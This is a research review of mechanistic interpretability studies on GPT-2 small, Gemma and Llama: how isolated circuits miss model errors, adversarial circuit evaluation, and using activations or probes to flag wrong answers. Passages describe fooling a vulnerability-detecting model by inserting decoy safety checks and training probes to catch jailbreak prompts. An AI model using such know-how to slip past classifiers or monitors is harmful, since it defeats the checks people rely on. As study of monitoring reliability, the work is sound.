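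The explanation is in how researchers isolate a circuit. Wang and colleagues defined theirs as a set of heads at particular positions in the sentence. The duplicate token heads, for example, belong to the circuit only at the giver's second mention, because no other name repeats in an ordinary prompt. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the output of every other pair of head and position with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes any information that output carried about the particular names in the prompt.

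When a prompt mentions Mary twice, the same heads in the full model also respond at her second mention and produce a signal to avoid Mary. In the isolated circuit, the averages erase that signal. The circuit can still detect only one repeated name, John, who is always the wrong answer, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary however often her name appears. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the giver's second mention.

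The difference was visible in individual heads. On prompts that mentioned both names twice, one S-inhibition head in the full model attended about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gave "John" more than twice as much attention. Two other S-inhibition heads attended mostly to "John" in both cases, which may be why the full model still usually answered correctly.

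Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from Mary's extra mentions to the heads that detect repetition. This added ten connections to the circuit's original 110 for the double-mention prompts and twenty for the triple-mention prompts, but no new heads. The logit difference fell to 1.621 and 0.974 respectively, or 77% and 79% of the full model's values. The model therefore seems to handle the new prompts largely with the same heads. However, the researchers chose these connections after seeing how the model behaved on the new prompts, so the repaired circuits explain that behaviour only after the fact.

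The unrepaired circuit would have been a poor forecasting tool. It captured about 90% of the model's logit difference on ordinary prompts, so a developer might reasonably have run it on the new prompts to find out whether the model would struggle. She would have expected little change with two mentions of Mary and none with three, but the model's logit difference fell by 39% and 65% respectively. The circuit's list of heads and positions was fitted too closely to the ordinary prompts. The verbal description of the heads as detectors of repeated names was a better guide because it does not specify which name they will detect, and it happened to carry over to the new prompts.

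### Whether the circuit was needed

Both groups of researchers confirmed that the algorithm correctly predicted the direction of the change. It was much less useful for predicting the size of the change. Taken literally, the algorithm implies that the model should choose at random when both names repeat, but the model usually chose correctly, and the algorithm can't be used to calculate how often. A developer who relied on it would have known which prompts to worry about but would have overestimated the error rate.

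Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. The effort needed might have been small. Anyone looking for a shortcut that solves the ordinary prompts is likely to notice that the right name is always the one that appears once, and the natural test is to mention that name again. None of these studies compared the researchers' prompts with prompts from people who had not seen the circuit, so they did not measure how much the circuit helped.

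The circuit did give a reason to expect failure before the test, because the duplicate token heads pointed to the repetition rule rather than the one about the last clause. But as with the parentheses networks, a tester who had thought of both rules could have run the model on a few altered prompts instead.

The circuit can also miss other failures on the same task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts that varied the names, the location and the object changing hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%.

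The three-step algorithm doesn't depend on the object, so knowing it wouldn't help anyone predict this failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the failure by looking through their results, but any tester who broke down the errors by object would have seen it without looking inside the model. They scored answers more strictly than Wang and colleagues, requiring the first word the model produced to be the right name. The failures therefore don't show that the model ranked the wrong name above the right one, since it may have produced some other word. Knowing how a circuit chooses between two names is little help in predicting whether the model will produce a name at all.

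Moghadasi and Ghaderi also tried to explain the failure from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys was active on almost all the prompts about keys, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of "key" and that this had disrupted the task. If the feature were to blame, removing it should have raised accuracy on these prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The explanation had seemed plausible mainly because the researchers already knew which prompts failed.

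### Letting a search find the failures

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) argue that inspecting circuits by hand for weaknesses is slow and takes a lot of experience. They instead had a computer search for failures, then used the circuit to explain them.

García-Carrasco and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should produce "O". They replaced the activations of each attention head with those from prompts that had a different third word, and identified the three heads whose replacement harmed performance most. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its initial letter.

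The search started from acronyms that the model completed correctly and changed only the third word. At each step, it used gradients to change the numbers representing that word in a direction that made an error more likely, then picked the noun closest to the result. The researchers repeated this until they had 1,000 prompts on which the model failed. They report that third words beginning with A were about six times more common among these prompts than in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times more common.

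García-Carrasco and colleagues then measured how much each head contributed to the wrong answers. One of the three heads, labelled 10.10 for its position in the model, contributed the most. It tended to raise the score of the letter Q when the third word began with A or S.

This may help someone repair the model, but it was not a prediction. The search could be run without knowing which heads belonged to the circuit, and the description of the circuit did not predict the result. According to the description, a head that copies the initial letter of the third word should support "A" when that word begins with A. The researchers learned that the description was wrong for some letters only after seeing the failures.

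The case study could have turned its explanation into a prediction, for instance by using the weights of head 10.10 to list other words that should produce a Q and then running the model on them. It shows that words beginning with A are overrepresented among the model's errors, but not how often the model fails on such words.

A gradient search was also not essential, because the search changed only one word. A tester could have run the model on every noun in the list and counted the errors by initial letter, which would also have given the missing error rates. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that trying replacements one by one becomes impractical as prompts get longer and the vocabulary grows, which is true when several words can change at once.

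### A possible weakness in detecting unsafe code

Later work has applied circuit methods to larger models and more practical tasks. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter Google model, classifies C and C++ code as containing a security flaw or not. The study used 472 functions, half of them vulnerable.

To find the important attention heads, Al Atiiq and colleagues compared how sharply each head focused on safe code and on vulnerable code. The five highest-ranked heads all focused more sharply on safe code. The researchers call these heads safety detectors and infer that they recognise precautions such as checks on the size of an input. In their view, the model classifies code as vulnerable when it detects no such precautions.

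The account implies that an attacker could fool the model by adding useless safety checks to vulnerable code. The checks would activate the safety detectors and make the model call the code safe. Al Atiiq and colleagues say that attackers "could theoretically" do this. They also suggest that the model may flag safe code as vulnerable if it is written in an unfamiliar style. They report no test of either prediction.

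One of Al Atiiq and colleagues' own results counts against the mechanism they proposed. If the model calls code vulnerable when its safety detectors are inactive, ablating a detector should make it call more code vulnerable. It should still catch the vulnerable functions but start to flag safe ones. They ablated one of the five heads, a supposed safety detector, and tested the model only on functions it had originally classified correctly. The share of vulnerable functions it caught instead fell from 100% to 61.5%, while it still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones.

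This isn't conclusive, because the head was the lowest-ranked of the five and is in the model's first layer, so ablating it may have disrupted much of the later processing. But the measure used to select the heads shows only that their attention is more concentrated on safe code, not that they recognise safety checks. The paper is also inconsistent about what its account implies. In one place it describes the model as defaulting to "vulnerable" when it detects no familiar precautions, but elsewhere, based on its ablation results, it describes a default towards "safe". It also describes how attackers might misuse the findings by writing code that avoids triggering the safety detectors, although on its account such code would be more likely to be flagged as vulnerable.

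Researchers could test this forecast by taking vulnerable functions that the model correctly flags, adding an irrelevant safety check to each, and counting how many it then calls safe. As a control, they could add the same amount of harmless code without a check, much as Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the giver. If only the safety checks changed the model's answers, that would support the forecast, although a security tester might well have thought of decoy checks without studying attention heads.

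## Whether circuits reproduce the mistakes of the full model

On an ordinary prompt about two people, the three-step algorithm proposed for GPT-2 small always gives the right name. The model prefers the wrong name on almost 1% of such prompts, so the algorithm can't be a complete account of what the model does. Researchers can test whether the circuit makes the same mistakes by isolating it and running it on the ordinary prompts that the model gets wrong.

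### How an average hides the errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets ten wrong. A circuit that gets all 1,000 right agrees with the model 99% of the time, yet it explains none of the errors. Li Zhang, Chuqin Geng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measure two kinds of agreement. If M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, C(x) is the circuit's answer and y(x) is the right answer, then

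correct agreement = P(C(x) = M(x) | M(x) = y(x))

error agreement = P(C(x) = M(x) | M(x) ≠ y(x)).

A circuit that gives a different wrong answer from the model's gets no credit. If ε is the model's error rate,

overall agreement = (1 − ε) × correct agreement + ε × error agreement.

In the example, this is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. A circuit that also reproduced all ten errors would score only one percentage point higher.

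Average logit differences hide errors in the same way. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.6 on 99 prompts and −0.5 on another, which it gets wrong. The average is 3.56. A circuit with a difference of 3.6 on all 100 prompts has a faithfulness of 3.6/3.56, or about 1.01, which looks almost perfect even though the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's mistake.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already shown that the two-name circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the circuit's logit difference was hundreds of times as large as the model's, presumably because the model's was close to zero. They urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

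Small test sets can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the published circuit gave the model's answer 99.00% of the time on 100 test prompts. At its usual error rate, GPT-2 small would get about one of 100 prompts wrong, so a circuit could score 99% without reproducing any of the model's errors.

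### Error agreement on different tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the published 26-head circuit alongside circuits from three automated methods, which select individual connections between components. ACDC removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The full model scored the wrong name above the right one on 884 of the 100,000 prompts in the test pool.

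They also studied a four-layer transformer that completes docstrings, the text that describes a Python function and its arguments. The model had to choose the next argument from 14 candidates and was wrong on 35% of the test prompts.

The table gives results under mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that, on average, the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything ablated.

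| Task and circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, published | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Two names, ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Two names, EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Two names, Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, published | 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
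| Docstring, ACDC | 129 connections | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

On the two-name task, the published circuit's overall agreement with the model works out at 98.8%. A rule that always gave the right name would do better, agreeing on 99.1% of prompts, but would reproduce none of the model's errors. Tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors but only half of the correct answers. Most of these circuits are therefore much more likely to give the right name than to repeat the model's mistake.

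The automated methods did not cause this by favouring correct answers, because all three scored circuits on how closely they matched the model, whether the model was right or wrong. They compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The EAP-IG docstring circuit doesn't show this gap. It reproduced the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers when averages were used as replacement activations, and reproduced both 66.3% of the time when the replacements came from another prompt (resample ablation). But the circuit's answer still differed from the model's about a third of the time in each case. When Zhang and colleagues instead learned replacement values that kept the circuit's output close to the model's, agreement rose to 89.9% on correct answers but fell to 60.0% on errors, so the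 gap returned. A gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. Switching from averages to resample ablation narrowed the published docstring circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

For larger models, Zhang and colleagues used subtraction problems and school science questions from a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. Although Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the harder science questions they used to find the circuit, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced only 54.4% of its errors, compared with 80.3% of its correct choices.

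### Close calls and rare errors

A model may make most of its errors when two answers have nearly equal scores. A small change in the scores could then change the answer, so a circuit might miss these errors simply because it copies the model slightly inaccurately. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's margin.

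On the two-name task, small margins explain little of the published circuit's result. The circuit matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The larger EAP-IG circuit was more sensitive to margins, but its two match rates still differed by nearly 40 points.

On the science questions, narrow margins explain more of the gap between how often circuits reproduce errors and how often they reproduce correct answers. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors'. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it was no worse at errors than at comparable correct answers. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes, even among answers with similar margins. The subtraction results are hard to interpret because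 only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable match.

In a separate experiment with ACDC on the two-name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the search. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are so rare, the reweighted circuits would imitate the model less well on ordinary prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, they would reproduce about 24 more errors but about 760 fewer correct answers. A search that used 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

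### Missing components or altered inputs

A circuit that fails to reproduce an error may lack a component that contributes to it. Alternatively, the ablation may cause the failure by changing the signals that the remaining heads receive. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

Researchers compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same automated method, on four tasks that include the two-name and docstring tasks. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, a faithfulness score based on KL divergence favoured the circuit that matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. On one task, they counted valid answers instead of matches. They then took 100 of these cases and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 of them, the score now favoured the better circuit, although the circuits had not changed.

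Error agreement also depends on the replacement values. For the published two-name circuit, it was 15.2% with averages, 40.6% with activations from another prompt, and 10.0% with learned values. On the harder science questions, adding a fixed correction to the score of each answer option raised one Qwen circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%, and its correct agreement also rose. Some of the missed errors may therefore have come from an overall bias towards certain options. A low score shows that the isolated circuit doesn't behave like the model, but showing that a particular component is missing requires a further experiment.

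### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on the two-name circuit. They treated each head at each position as a separate node, which gave 3,574 possible additions to the 26 nodes already in the circuit. At each step, their search used gradients to pick promising nodes, added them singly or in groups, and measured the result. It rewarded error agreement, penalised larger circuits, and heavily penalised any fall in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

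The final version added 63 nodes to the original circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the full model got wrong, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. The share of the model's correct answers that it reproduced fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original.

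Two comparisons help show how much the choice of nodes mattered. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%, so adding almost any heads helped somewhat. Raising the score of the giver's name by a fixed amount, with about the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The improvement also held under resample ablation, which the search had not used: error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose too. The original circuit therefore probably omitted something relevant. On another 5,200 prompts, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had meant to allow.

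In one of the 137 extra errors that the restored nodes produced, Courtney gives a bone to Sara and the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the giver's name. This information changes the S-inhibition heads' signal, and transferring only that change to the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

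To test the role of the object, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information the added heads took from it with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The researchers do not know which property of the object matters. A second route, through first-layer heads that process the recipient's name, could by itself account for 35 of the errors.

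Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found that GPT-2 small failed far more often on prompts about "the keys". This experiment shows one way an object can affect the choice between names. The explanation is still after the fact, because the researchers started from known errors.

### What happens to the compact explanation

The repair increases the circuit from 26 nodes to 89, which is still only about 2.5% of the combinations of head and position in the search. But neither count includes the blocks that transform each token's numbers separately, which Zhang and colleagues left running throughout.

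Going by the reported figures, the original circuit gave the model's answer on about 98.6% of the 26,000 prompts, and the larger one on about 98.7%. More than tripling the size of the circuit therefore barely improved overall agreement. The larger circuit is much more useful for predicting when the model fails, though it still leaves a quarter of the model's errors unexplained.

The particular 63 nodes may also matter less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but those found for one group of words generally helped with other groups too. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits performed different computations. A second search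 on the two-name task might likewise find different additions that worked about as well.

Makou and colleagues also found that the stated size of a circuit can be misleading. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search did not select. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Much of the measured accuracy of a circuit with few components may therefore come from connections that the explanation leaves out.

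### Whether a circuit has to explain failure

A defender of the published circuit could reply that it was meant to explain how the model succeeds. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the circuit's ability to perform the task as well as the whole model, and a circuit that is always right meets that standard. Mueller and colleagues accept two goals as legitimate and propose one score for finding components that improve performance and another for matching the full model, including its unwanted behaviour.

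This is a fair defence of a limited claim, but it does not cover the automated methods, whose objective was to match the model's output. It also fits poorly with the reasons Wang and colleagues give for studying mechanisms, which include predicting out-of-distribution behaviour and finding and fixing errors. The second of Mueller and colleagues' scores does not settle whether a circuit explains errors either, because it uses average logit differences. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 is close to ideal on that score at its own size, even if it reproduces only 15% of the errors.

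The reply would be stronger if separate parts of the model produced its successes and failures. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found something like this in language models that make mistakes when balancing parentheses in code. Many components promote an answer independently of one another. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, while others often promote the wrong token, and errors occur when the unreliable ones have more influence. A circuit containing only the reliable components could explain the successes well without explaining the errors. The researchers' correction method raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability.

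On the two-name task, success and failure are harder to separate because most of the recovered errors passed through S-inhibition heads already in the published circuit. These heads help the model succeed on most prompts but contribute to its errors when given different information about the object, so an account of only their successful behaviour is incomplete.

### Looking for the worst cases

Adversarial circuit evaluation is a search for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied it to circuits for the two-name task, the docstring task and comparing years. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs for all million pairs.

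For the two-name circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Divergence was especially high on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. This is plausible, but four of the ten worst pairs, including the very worst, involve a basketball. The data contained only eight objects, so the researchers would need to test new ones to separate romance from other explanations.

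They had also allowed the two prompts in a pair to mention different objects and places, which is a harsher test than the one originally used to find the circuit. With matching objects and places, the average divergence fell to 0.59, though the worst was still 8.83. In each of the ten worst cases, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the name of the giver. For example, when Rachel gives Brandon a kiss, the circuit outputs "Rachel". In all ten prompts, the two people also "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the wording may matter as much as the object.

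Here the circuit makes mistakes that the model does not, which is the reverse of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied. A developer who used the isolated circuit to predict the model's answers could therefore miss real errors and expect errors that never happen.

The year circuit matched the full model much more closely. Given "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 94. The largest divergence between the circuit and the model was 5.31, or 0.60 with matched prompts. Even in the ten worst unmatched pairs, the circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the worst pairs were predictable, because a late year such as 1694 leaves few valid endings, while the replacement activations come from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any ending. But these results don't show that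 the circuit can explain the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues left the task out because earlier researchers had reported that the model's top answer was always correct.

### Familiar errors and new kinds of input

Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired circuit on new prompts, but these used the same kinds of sentence as the search. A node that carries information about "bone" could help on new prompts about bones, but this wouldn't show how the circuit handles objects that never appeared in the prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect circuits to do worse on untested inputs. They ask what would happen if a prompt said that Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb, but they did not test this.

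The repaired circuit also consists of heads at particular positions. If a prompt mentions the recipient twice, the circuit may again lose the information that makes the full model less certain, unless one of the added nodes happens to cover the second mention.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples researchers need to put an upper limit on a circuit's worst-case divergence from the full model. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample's 96th-percentile divergence is an upper limit for 95% of all cases. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so even a larger sample would give no limit for prompts with a new object or sentence structure.

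The *MIB* benchmark is a slightly stricter test, since its private test set for the two-name task uses names and objects that are absent from the public training and test data. For an even stricter test, researchers could use the finding that the object influences the S-inhibition heads to predict which new objects will make the model choose the wrong name, and record their predictions before running the model. They would also need to compare these predictions with a forecast based only on behaviour, such as one from the model's error rate on similar objects.

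## Predicting errors on shifted inputs from internal activations

Researchers can run the whole model, rather than an isolated circuit, on a new prompt and use its activations to judge whether its answer is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) tests whether activations known to affect the answer predict its correctness better than other activations or the model's confidence in its output.

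### Scoring a prediction about correctness

Each method gives every answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues compare the methods by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

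A high AUC-ROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in Huang and colleagues' test sets, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 4% of all answers are wrong, 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, although the AUC-ROC is the same. Acting on the alarm can also do harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic with an AUC-ROC of 0.94 whose interventions could lower a system's success rate.

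### Finding a causal variable by swapping activations

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks asks which country a city is in. A typical prompt gives one example and leaves the second country blank:

`{"city": "Lima", "country": "Peru"}, {"city": "Kyoto", "country": "`

The simplified model of this task has three steps: read the city, retrieve its country, and output the country. The retrieved country is the proposed causal variable. To find out where the network represents it, researchers swap activations between prompts:

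1. Run the network on the Kyoto prompt and on another prompt that asks about Nairobi, and save the activations.
2. Run the Kyoto prompt again, but replace part of the activation at the last token of "Kyoto" with the same part of the activation from "Nairobi".
3. Check whether the network now outputs "Kenya", as the simplified model implies.

Replacing the whole activation would also transfer everything else the network had computed about Nairobi. Huang and colleagues therefore replace only the part that lies in a subspace, a limited set of directions. If b is the activation from the Kyoto prompt and s is the one from the Nairobi prompt, the new activation is

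b − QᵀQb + QᵀQs,

where the rows of the matrix Q are the chosen directions. For example, suppose that activations had only two numbers, (3, 8) for Kyoto and (5, 1) for Nairobi, and that the subspace covered only the first. The new activation would be (5, 8).

Distributed alignment search finds the directions by adjusting Q, with the network's weights fixed, until swaps produce the expected answers as reliably as possible. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the network had answered correctly. For the city task, swaps worked best at the last token of the city's name, around layers 13 and 14.

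### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Once researchers have located the variable, they can use it to check answers to new prompts. Suppose a prompt gives two example cities, both in Suriname, and then asks about Kyoto. The network might retrieve "Japan" but answer "Suriname" because it copies the examples. Counterfactual simulation is designed to detect such a mismatch:

1. Run the network on the new prompt, and save its answer and the part of its activations that represents the country.
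2. Insert that part into several familiar prompts that the network is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the network gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt.

If k is the number of familiar prompts, the score is

score = (number of matching answers) / k.

If nine of ten familiar prompts now produce "Japan" and one produces "Suriname", the network's answer of "Suriname" scores 0.1 and is probably wrong, whereas "Japan" would have scored 0.9. A second version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of counting matches, which avoids extracting an answer from the text.

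The method checks whether the answer follows from the variable, not whether the variable's value is correct. If the network had firmly stored the wrong country for Kyoto, it would also give that country on the familiar prompts, and the wrong answer would get a high score.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. Researchers train a classifier on the located part of the activations to distinguish between the possible countries. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely country. A representation that clearly indicates Japan might score 0.97, while one halfway between Japan and China might score 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the network's answer, so in the example it could be high even though the network answers "Suriname", because the stored country is clearly Japan.

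### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The other four tasks were choosing between two names, judging whether a price falls within a range, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. In the last task, the user quotes a passage and asks which book it comes from, and the model fails if it names the book.

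The researchers changed the prompts for each task in two ways that left the right answer or the rule for finding it unchanged. For instance, they replaced English names with Chinese ones and added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to exam questions. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate, and its accuracy fell by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

They compared their methods with two alternatives. The first was output confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which they tried in four versions. The second was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using activations from a conventional location such as the last token of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables. They tuned all methods only on familiar prompts.

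The table gives the AUC-ROC for seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column shows whichever of the four versions did best on each shift, which somewhat overstates how well confidence performs, because nobody would know the best version in advance.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
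| Two names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Cities, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. That figure seems to be in percentage points, because the best single version of output confidence averages about 0.72 across the ten shifts, while counterfactual simulation averages about 0.86, judging by its individual scores.

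Confidence did better when the Harry Potter passages were longer, which barely affected the model's accuracy. It also did slightly better on ordinary exam questions, scoring 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions cover many subjects and share only a multiple-choice format, so the simplified model leaves out most of how the network answers them.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation grew as the city task became harder for the model. When both example cities were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence measure scored about the same as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). When both were in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence measure's score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. A developer who compared the two methods only on mild shifts would have had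 no reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, which takes more work.

### How much the causal variables contributed

Counterfactual simulation uses different activations from the baselines, and it also reruns the model many times and compares the answers. The two probes differ only in where they read the activations, so they are easier to compare. Moving the probe from the last token to the causal variable raised the average AUC-ROC across the ten shifts from about 0.71 to 0.78.

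Even this understates the difference on tasks where the two probes read from different locations. For the exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable was at the last token, so the two probes scored almost the same. On the other six shifts, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.11 higher on average. When the researchers reworded the two-name prompts, the last-token probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing, while the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665. But a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.749, so causal features were not always more robust.

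Value probing was less successful, averaging about 0.75 across the ten shifts, only slightly above output confidence. On the prompts with examples from Suriname it scored 0.652, well below either probe. It may have scored poorly there because it doesn't use the model's answer, so it can't detect when the model retrieves the right country but copies the wrong one.

A feature's causal role is a useful but imperfect guide to whether it will predict behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that variables generally predicted correctness better when swapping them produced the expected answer more often. However, some activations in early layers passed the swapping test almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. The researchers think the model computes these easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the parentheses experiment, by contrast, some attention patterns predicted a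 rule that they did not help carry out.

### What kind of prediction this is

All of these methods read activations at run time, so developers could not have used them before release to discover that examples from Suriname cause errors. The methods also predict only whether an answer is right. A developer using a probe might learn that the answer is likely to be wrong without learning what it will be, whereas one using counterfactual simulation already has the answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

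Sometimes the right answer is easy to check without looking inside the model. For example, a short program can tell whether a price is within a range. For the two-name task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value of the causal variable to come from either the prompt or the model's answer. Anyone who takes it from the prompt already knows which name is right and could compare that name with the model's answer, so the score of 0.997 may overstate how useful the method would be when the right answer is unknown.

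The shifts leave the task unchanged, which favours counterfactual simulation because it checks whether the network still uses a familiar mechanism. If a prompt called for a different mechanism, the network might answer correctly and the method could still flag the answer as wrong. The method also requires a simplified model of the task before anyone can look for that model's variables. Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will eventually propose such models, and note that even a partial one, such as the shared format of exam questions, has some predictive value.

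It is unclear how well the results apply to larger models. On familiar city prompts with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and confidence scored at most 0.649. The researchers did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost, and they report no results on shifted prompts for either size.

### Sparse autoencoders on new kinds of prompts

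Distributed alignment search looks for a variable that a researcher has already proposed. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without being told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. Its first half turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its second half uses them to rebuild the activation:

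x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. There is no list of the model's true concepts to check the features against, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether they are meaningful.

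If the features correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so might generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model.

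The training data included four jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get round a model's safeguards. It also included harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as asking how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set came from other collections of prompts and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless requests, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

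The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC-ROC above 0.999. Classifiers using a single sparse-autoencoder feature did worse even on the training data. Those using about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected.

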